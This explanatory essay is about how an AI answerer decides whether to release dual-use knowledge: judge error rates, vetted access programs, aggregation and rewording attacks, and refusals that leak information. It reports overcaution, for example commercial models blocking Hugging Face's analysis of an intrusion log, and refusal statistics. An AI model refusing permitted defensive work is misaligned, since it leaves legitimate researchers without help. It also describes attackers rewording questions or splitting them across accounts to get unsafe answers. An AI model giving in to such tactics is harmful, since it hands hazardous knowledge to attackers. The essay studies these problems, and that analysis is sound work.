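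Weidener and colleagues tested five models with four alternative versions of the general instructions that come before a question. The refusal rates of two Anthropic models moved by at most 6.7 points, while those of the other three moved by between 27 and 87 points. But 99.8% of the refusals by Anthropic's models gave the same kind of reason. Weidener and colleagues think a fixed set of standard refusals explains this better than case-by-case judgment, and a crude rule like that would give very stable verdicts.

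Verdicts can also change between versions of a model. Weidener and colleagues scored each model on how much more often it refused the strictly controlled questions than the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its predecessors and was no better at recognizing the dangerous questions.

### How often a judge gets the sign wrong

Suppose an answer's true effect is 0.5, where positive numbers mean it helps defenders more. If the unit is a hundred burglaries, the answer is about as useful as the one about garage doors. Each judge's estimate has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of estimates fall between −0.5 and 1.5. A judge gets the sign wrong when the error is below −0.5, which happens 31% of the time.

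Suppose nine judges make unrelated errors and their estimates are averaged. The standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of judges, so here it is 1/√9, or a third. To reverse the sign, the error must be at least one and a half standard deviations below zero, which happens 7% of the time. If the nine judges vote instead, the majority is wrong about 11% of the time, because voting discards information about how confident each judge was.

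How often a judge gets the sign wrong depends heavily on the size of the true effect. One judge would be wrong 2% of the time if the effect were 2, and 46% of the time if it were 0.1. Mistakes about effects near zero matter little unless a great deal is at stake.

Averaging reduces only the errors that judges don't share. The table compares unrelated errors with two kinds of shared error. In one, half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) comes from something that affects all the judges, such as a misleading textbook they have all read. In the other, every judge underrates defenders by 0.7 in addition to making unrelated errors.

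| Number of judges | Wrong sign, unrelated errors | Wrong sign, half the variance shared | Wrong sign, everyone underrates defenders by 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 58% |
| 9 | 7% | 25% | 73% |
| 100 | Less than 0.001% | 24% | 98% |

If judges share half the variance, adding more of them cannot bring the error rate below 24%. If they have a fixed bias larger than the true effect, adding judges raises the error rate, because their average converges on a value with the wrong sign.

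Studies of agreement can't detect a bias that all judges share. If every judge underrates defenders by 0.7, their estimates differ from one another exactly as much as they would without the bias. So the spread among Greene and colleagues' experts shows that individual judges make large errors, but not whether they have errors in common. All 18 came from the United States, Canada or Europe. A panel of only biologists would probably agree more closely than Boddie and colleagues' mixed group, but its estimates wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

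AI judges probably share more of their errors than people do, because they learn from much of the same text and companies train them in similar ways. Eight models reviewing the same software all missed the same 23 flaws. The five experts on Landolt and colleagues' panel were all the same model. Li and colleagues used models from three companies to label how dangerous each question was, which is better than using one model three times, but the three models still aren't independent judges.

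### One judge for millions of people

An AI that answers the public makes one judgment per question and repeats it to everyone who asks. Suppose 1,000 different answers would each help defenders by 0.5, and 1,000 people ask for each one. If each person had a separate human adviser, about 310 of the 1,000 people asking each question would be wrongly refused, and the other 690 could pass the answer on. A single AI judge with the same error rate would wrongly refuse about as many requests in total, but they would all be for the same 310 or so answers, which nobody would get.

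Repeating the same verdict is a drawback for giving out useful answers, but it helps withhold harmful ones. If an answer helps attackers by 0.5, each adviser would wrongly release it 31% of the time. A burglar who asked nine advisers would have a 96% chance of getting the answer from at least one, and if he asked 1,000 he would almost certainly get it. The single AI judge would release about 310 of the 1,000 harmful answers and withhold the rest, however many people asked.

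This assumes that the AI answers consistently, and the rewording tests suggest that it often doesn't. In Uppaal and colleagues' data, a person who tried all five wordings would have received at least one unsafe answer to about 47% of the questions. Attackers have more reason to keep trying than a homeowner who gives up after one refusal. Unstable verdicts therefore tend to favor attackers, even when the verdicts are right on average.

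A bias that runs across many questions does more damage than an error about one. If an answerer reacts to alarming words, as Wintermute and colleagues suspect the filters they tested do, it will make errors across the whole field of infectious disease. With a bias of 0.7 against defenders, it would refuse 58% of the useful answers in that field instead of 31%. People working on vaccines and diagnostic tests would face repeated refusals, while someone with a hidden purpose and a harmless-sounding question might face none.

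## Choosing what the answerer releases

An answerer has to respond even though its verdicts are sometimes wrong and sometimes change with the wording of a question. It can answer in full, give only the part that helps defenders, wait, answer vetted defenders first, or decline. Each choice depends on a different judgment, and a mistake is much more serious for some choices than for others.

### Five ways to respond

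Releasing a full answer requires confidence that it helps defenders more than attackers. If a harmful answer would do as much damage as a useful one would do good, the judge has to be more than 50% sure of this. If it would do nine times as much damage, the judge has to be more than 90% sure.

An answerer can release only the defensive part, for example by telling people which lock to buy without saying what is wrong with the old one. The judge then has to know whether attackers could work out the fault from the advice. Owners also have less reason to replace the old lock quickly if nobody tells them about the fault.

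If an answer is delayed, someone has to alert the defenders in the meantime. An answerer can't contact a manufacturer, so someone at the company running it has to pass the finding on. Otherwise, the delay doesn't protect anyone from attackers who find the fault themselves.

Answering vetted defenders first means judging people instead of the knowledge, because someone has to decide who is a defender and who will keep quiet.

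Declining to answer requires the least accuracy in judging whether the answer favors offense or defense. But in Landolt and colleagues' game, keeping a new model from both sides leaves both with the old one, so the defender gets no lead.

| Response | What the judge has to know | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Which side gains more | Attackers keep the knowledge for good |
| Defensive part only | Whether attackers can work back to the attack | The same as a full answer, or owners who don't act |
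| Delay | Whether defenders will finish before attackers find out | Attacks during the wait |
| Vetted defenders first | Who is a defender and who will keep quiet | A leak, or exposed defenders outside the group |
| Decline | Very little | Defenders go without, and probably nobody notices |

### What people can take back

One argument for caution when a judge is unsure is that disclosing a secret is much easier than making a disclosed fact secret again. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to improve the long-run future, included this point about secrets in a summary of other people's arguments about information hazards.

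Suppose a judge is 70% sure an answer would prevent 100 burglaries, and thinks that otherwise it would cause 100. Answering now would prevent 40 on average (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100). Suppose also that a test next month will show which it is, and that waiting loses a fifth of the benefit. Waiting would prevent 56 on average (0.7 × 80), because the judge will answer only if the test shows that the answer would prevent burglaries. So it can be right to wait even when answering now would do more good than harm.

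If the judge is 95% sure, answering now prevents 90 burglaries and waiting prevents 76, so it is better to answer.

Waiting is useful only if the test happens and someone looks at the case again. Otherwise, waiting is the same as declining and prevents nothing. The answerer can still release the answer later, but that won't undo the burglaries that happened in the meantime.

According to an essay that Nonlinear summarizes, secrecy should be a rare, short-term tool because its benefits are easy to see while its harms build up slowly and unnoticed. An answerer could allow for this by setting a date by which someone must review each refusal, which is needed anyway because verdicts go out of date.

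### Three answers

How much the judge's uncertainty matters depends on the answer. Here are three invented ones:

- **The car app.** A fault in a car maker's phone app lets strangers unlock cars. The maker can repair it on its own servers overnight, for everyone except a few drivers with an old version.
- **The marble stain.** A cheap household mixture stains marble permanently. No coating keeps it out and no cleaner removes it, so owners of marble buildings can do nothing.
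- **The window latch.** A stranger can open a common type of window latch from outside. Owners can prevent this by fitting a small metal plate, but they have to do it one window at a time.

The method is the same as for the garage doors. For all three answers, suppose the chance that attackers would find the weakness anyway is between 5% and 50%, most likely 30%. Suppose also that the share of attacks that would still happen if attackers learned of the weakness only from the answer is between 25% and 100%, most likely 50%. The answers differ only in the share of attacks that a fix would stop.

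The table counts attacks for every 1,000 that would happen if attackers found the weakness themselves and nobody had a fix.

| Answer | Share of attacks the fix stops | Effect at the likeliest estimates | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car app | 97% to 100%, likeliest 99% | About 290 fewer | 20 fewer | 500 fewer |
| Marble stain | 0% | 350 more | 950 more | 125 more |
| Window latch | 30% to 70%, likeliest 50% | 25 more | 650 more | About 310 fewer |

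The answer about the car app favors defenders, and the answer about the marble stain favors attackers, regardless of how many attackers would have found them. A judge can therefore estimate that number badly and still correctly identify which side each answer favors.

Even so, a short delay is better than a full and immediate answer to the question about the car app, because telling the maker first takes one night and protects almost everyone.

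The verdict on the marble stain depends on there being no defense. The belief that there is none can be wrong, as it was for the new botulinum strain. If someone found a cleaner that could undo 60% of the stains, the most likely effect of the answer would change from 350 more successful attacks to 40 fewer.

Nobody can estimate the numbers for the window latch precisely enough to be sure which side the answer favors. It would favor defenders if the chance that burglars find the fault anyway were 34% instead of 30%, or if 54% of owners fitted the plate in time instead of 50%.

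For the latch, a better response is one that depends less on whether the full answer favors offense or defense. Suppose the answerer recommends the plate without explaining the fault, and 40% of owners fit it instead of 50%. If burglars learn nothing from the advice, there will be 120 fewer burglaries. The advice still helps on average as long as the chance that burglars work out the fault from it is below 57%. But if there was only a 5% chance that they would have found the fault anyway, that limit falls to 7%, so the answerer still has to judge both chances.

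### Fixed rules or a verdict each time

An answerer can follow a fixed rule for a whole class of questions, such as always answering those about window locks, instead of judging each answer. The rule is better than a judge if the share of answers in the class that favor the same side is larger than the share the judge gets right.

Suppose a class contains 100 answers. Ninety help defenders by 1 each, and the other ten help attackers. A judge who gets the sign wrong 31% of the time, the rate from the earlier example, releases about 62 of the useful answers and three of the harmful ones. The table shows the net benefit of each policy.

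| Damage from each harmful answer | Answer everything | Judge each one | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 59 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | 47 | 0 |
| 20 | −110 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | −410 | −93 | 0 |

Judging case by case is the best policy only if a harmful answer does about 4 to 20 times as much damage as a useful one does good. Below that range, it is better to answer everything, and above it to refuse everything. A real judge would probably spot very harmful answers more easily than slightly harmful ones, which would widen the range. A bias that affects the whole class would narrow it.

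People can also read rules in advance and criticize them, and if the class a rule covers is easy to recognize, rewording a question doesn't change the result. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes such rules for biological data, sorting it into levels by hazard, with tighter controls at the higher levels.

A rule based on topic is often too crude. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) gives the example of a model that avoids every topic related to children. This blocks malicious uses, but it also prevents child-safety experts from using the model and may push them toward less secure models they can modify themselves.

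Judging from the three invented answers, rules could instead depend on the state of the defense. If a fix exists and will reach nearly everyone, the answerer can release the answer once whoever makes the fix is ready. If no defense exists, it declines and sets a date to review that decision. In cases between these, it gives only the defensive part or judges the case individually. Other people can check whether a fix exists more easily than a judgment about which side gains more, although they still need a technical expert.

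### Answers that add up

A journal editor usually sees a whole paper, but an answerer may see only one piece of what someone is assembling.

Database operators have long had this problem. Suppose a company will disclose the total pay of any group of employees but never one person's salary. Someone asks for the total for a team of ten, then for the same team without its manager. Both answers follow the rule, but subtracting the second from the first gives the manager's salary. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes the usual protection, which is to check the answers already given before deciding whether to answer a new question.

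Some biology tools now include a similar check. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a system that screens genetic designs by examining a whole series of requests, including whether separate pieces fit together and how large the total has become. The paper calls this check necessary but not sufficient, because someone may find a new way to disguise the pieces.

People can also split their questions between accounts, friends or different companies' answerers. To guard against this, an answerer that serves the public would have to assume that any of its users might be working together, and keep a record of everything it has told anyone. If 19 strangers have each collected a harmless piece of information, it might unfairly refuse the twentieth to a vaccine researcher who has never seen the others.

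Scientific knowledge is also harder to track than salaries. A database auditor can calculate exactly what someone can deduce from a set of salary totals, but nobody can list everything a clever person could deduce from 19 facts about chemistry, especially with help from another AI system.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

Database researchers also found that refusing a question can reveal the information the refusal was meant to protect. Suppose someone knows that three employees earn $150,000 in total and asks how much the highest-paid one earns. If the answer is $50,000, all three must earn $50,000, so a system that protects individual salaries refuses. If the answer is $70,000, it doesn't reveal who earns what, so the system answers. But anyone who knows how the system works can infer from a refusal that all three earn $50,000.

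The solution is to decide whether to refuse a question without looking at the true answer. The system refuses the question about the highest salary whatever the figures are, because for some possible figures the answer would reveal the salaries. *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, calls this simulatable auditing and notes that refusals made this way provably reveal nothing about the actual data.

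An answerer can reveal which locks have serious faults by refusing to discuss them. Suppose it says that 95 of the 100 locks on the market have no serious fault and refuses to discuss the other five. A burglar can ask about all 100 and find out in a few minutes which five to study. If the answerer refuses to discuss any of the locks, the burglar learns nothing, but the owners of the 95 sound locks don't get a reassuring answer.

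If a judge decides case by case, after seeing the true answer, a decision to withhold it can reveal that a weakness exists. A fixed rule for the whole class of questions avoids this leak, which is a strong argument for rules wherever that knowledge would help attackers.

Even a list of forbidden topics can be dangerous. Nonlinear's summary describes a proposal from SecureDNA, a project that screens DNA orders, under which almost no one except a hazard's discoverers would learn that anyone considers it hazardous.

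Nonlinear's summary leaves open how often refusals backfire in practice because, as with past secrets, people hear mostly about the failures.

### The person asking

An answerer usually can't tell why someone is asking, and attackers and defenders can ask the same question. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) notes that software filters face this problem when an attacker and someone investigating an attack submit the same malicious code, since the code alone can't show which of them sent it.

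In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in by an AI agent. Its security team wanted AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the leading commercial models blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The team instead used a downloadable Chinese model, GLM-5.2, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

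Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, concludes that access rules bind defenders but not attackers. He discloses that his company sells AI software to the military and so has a commercial interest in those rules. He concedes that the danger is real, since intruders steal credentials to get the kind of access a verified defender would have. Hugging Face itself says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

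The obvious remedy is to give the answerer more information about who is asking.

### Differential access

*Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 proposal, develops this idea for AI systems that can hack. It describes three approaches to differential access, which means shaping who can use such a system so that defenders have the advantage. Developers would promote wide use of low-risk capabilities, manage access to medium-risk ones, and by default deny access to the highest-risk ones, except for a few chosen defenders.

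To choose those defenders, a developer considers an organization's ability to use the system safely and how much other people depend on that organization. Makers of operating systems would come first, because their repairs protect millions of users. Smaller security firms and researchers would get partial access, and everyone else would get a version with safeguards.

The proposal suggests using the difficulty of the tasks a system can do as a rough measure of risk. It doesn't require developers to work out which side the system helps more, because it treats that question as too hard. This may be reasonable for a whole model, but it works badly for single answers. Describing the faulty window latch would take little skill, but it could help burglars a lot.

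One of its suggestions suits an answerer well, though. The owner of a very capable system could keep it private and use it to test other organizations' defenses for them. Similarly, an answerer could help a trusted workshop test a customer's latch and report whether it holds, without publishing how to open it. This would tell the customer what she needs to know while revealing to burglars at most that some latches fail.

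AI companies already use differential access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most cybersecurity work, while verified professionals face fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which requires a government photo ID and takes about two days. The highest is for organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

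OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes giving advanced tools to vetted partners who work on defenses against biological threats. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a less restricted service for selected institutions and acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

Vetting works less well for answers than for models, because a company can't take back an answer. If 20 attackers apply with false papers and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one gets the answer is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Checking identity isn't enough either. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models handle biological questions, notes that intent is harder to verify than identity and that verified users can share their credentials.

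For sensitive biological data, one alternative is to let researchers work inside a secure computer system and have someone check what they take out. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* recommends this for data at the most hazardous levels. This approach protects large datasets better than it protects an answer a person can remember.

### Who counts as a defender

Someone has to decide who counts as a defender, and the decision is partly political. In June 2026 Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited its own new model to customers the administration had approved, while saying that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. *Industry and academia call on administration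 to free Anthropic's AI model* (Kelley, 2026) reports that more than 30 people from industry and universities had already signed a letter calling for the release of Anthropic's model, partly so that weaknesses in networks could be repaired.

A later White House program gave "trusted partners" early access to models. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described widespread uncertainty about the program among companies that wanted to join.

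Nationality is a poor test of who is a defender. Mosk lists Huawei and Kaspersky among the firms that Anthropic's rules exclude. Anthropic may have good security reasons for this, but people in many countries use Huawei's network equipment and Kaspersky's security software, and they lose protection too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) raises the same concern about whole countries, whose defenders might lose access because of price or another government's export decision while their adversaries still have powerful tools.

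A program that favors capable organizations will tend to leave out small ones, although they may benefit indirectly if their suppliers make better products. *Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that water utilities, schools and hospitals are attractive targets and often can't afford even basic security. Independent researchers can also be left out. Mosk counts about 7,200 outside people and teams who received credit for finding at least one software flaw in 2024, and none of them got access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's newer program accepts individual researchers, but only on its paid plans.

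*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) adds that limiting a model to a small group makes defense depend on one company's private choices and makes results hard for others to reproduce. It favors giving verified access to many more people and monitoring use. OpenAI has taken this approach in its cybersecurity program, which includes thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

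For a single answer, however, sharing it with more people makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 1% chance of passing the answer on, the chance of a leak is about 39% with 50 recipients and more than 99% with 500. A judge who shares the answer with most defenders can't keep it from attackers for long. Vetted access therefore suits answers like the one about the car app, where a few people can make a repair that protects everyone. It helps much less with the window latch, where thousands of owners have to act.

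### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes a way to favor defenders without choosing who they are. In *d/acc* (2025) he calls for building technologies that shift the balance toward defense without giving more power to central authorities. He thinks the two aims belong together because free and democratic societies do best when defense is easy. When defense is hard, he expects general conflict that ends in rule by the strongest.

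Under this approach, the answerer would give the metal plate, the better lock or the improved ventilation system to everybody. The answerer wouldn't keep a list of approved defenders, so no government or company could use one to shut out its rivals. The approach suits answers that protect people against existing attacks, like the garage-door brace, because an attacker gains little from such answers.

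A general preference for defense still depends on someone recognizing which answers are defensive, and people disagree about this, as Nielsen's examples of missile shields and vaccines showed. It also doesn't settle what to do with an answer that helps both sides, such as an explanation of the window latch.

*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a LessWrong post, questions whether defense can keep up at all. It argues that destroying something has always been easier than keeping it in order, and that during very rapid AI progress a small lead in intelligence could give one side a decisive advantage in attack. The first argument is too general to settle a particular case, since defenders of software can remove a flaw completely. The second is more serious, because defenses that people adopt voluntarily take time to spread. People cleaned up smog and acid rain after years of damage, but such a delayed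 response is possible only if they survive the early damage.

### Whether a more capable answerer would judge better

A much more capable AI system would probably improve some of these estimates a great deal, and one might hope it would make them accurate enough to remove the need for cautious rules. It could ask many weaker systems the same question to see how easily they find the answer, search for a fix itself, and test whether the fix breaks anything. For the car app and the marble stain, most of the effort goes into finding out whether a fix exists.

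For the window latch, knowing how burglars will respond is not enough. Suppose the answerer knows exactly that burglars have a 30% chance of finding the fault anyway, and that half of the burglaries would follow if they learned of it only from the answer. If it still can't tell whether 30% or 70% of owners will fit the plate, the result ranges from 155 more burglaries at 30% to 105 fewer at 70%. How many owners fit the plate depends on things like its price and whether a newspaper picks up the story.

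People also change their behavior in response to the answerer. Mosk found that after Project Glasswing began, many outside researchers moved to software the new model wasn't searching. Attackers can do the same. If the answerer calls a latch safe and they trust it, fewer owners will buy plates. A capable system might predict some of this, but it would have to forecast how its own statements affect millions of people, including some who are trying to mislead it.

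Greater ability also raises the stakes, because more of its answers would be Einstein cases, in which a mistaken release does the most harm.

Some of the disagreement is about how to define "the defender." People have to decide whether it means one owner or all owners, and whether it includes a government that also spies on other countries. A more capable system can't discover the answers, and the verdict may depend on them.

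Finally, people would find its verdicts hard to check. They could score its forecasts, such as how many owners will have fitted the plate by March, and a system that does well on many of these deserves more trust. But a judge that is wrong one time in ten about which side an answer favors would still get 20 verdicts in a row right 12% of the time, and it would take 29 correct verdicts in a row to bring that chance below 5%. People would also need to know the truth in all 29 cases. That is seldom possible for refusals, so the record they could check would consist mostly of answers the system judged safe to release. Other AI systems could review its reasoning, but they may share its errors.
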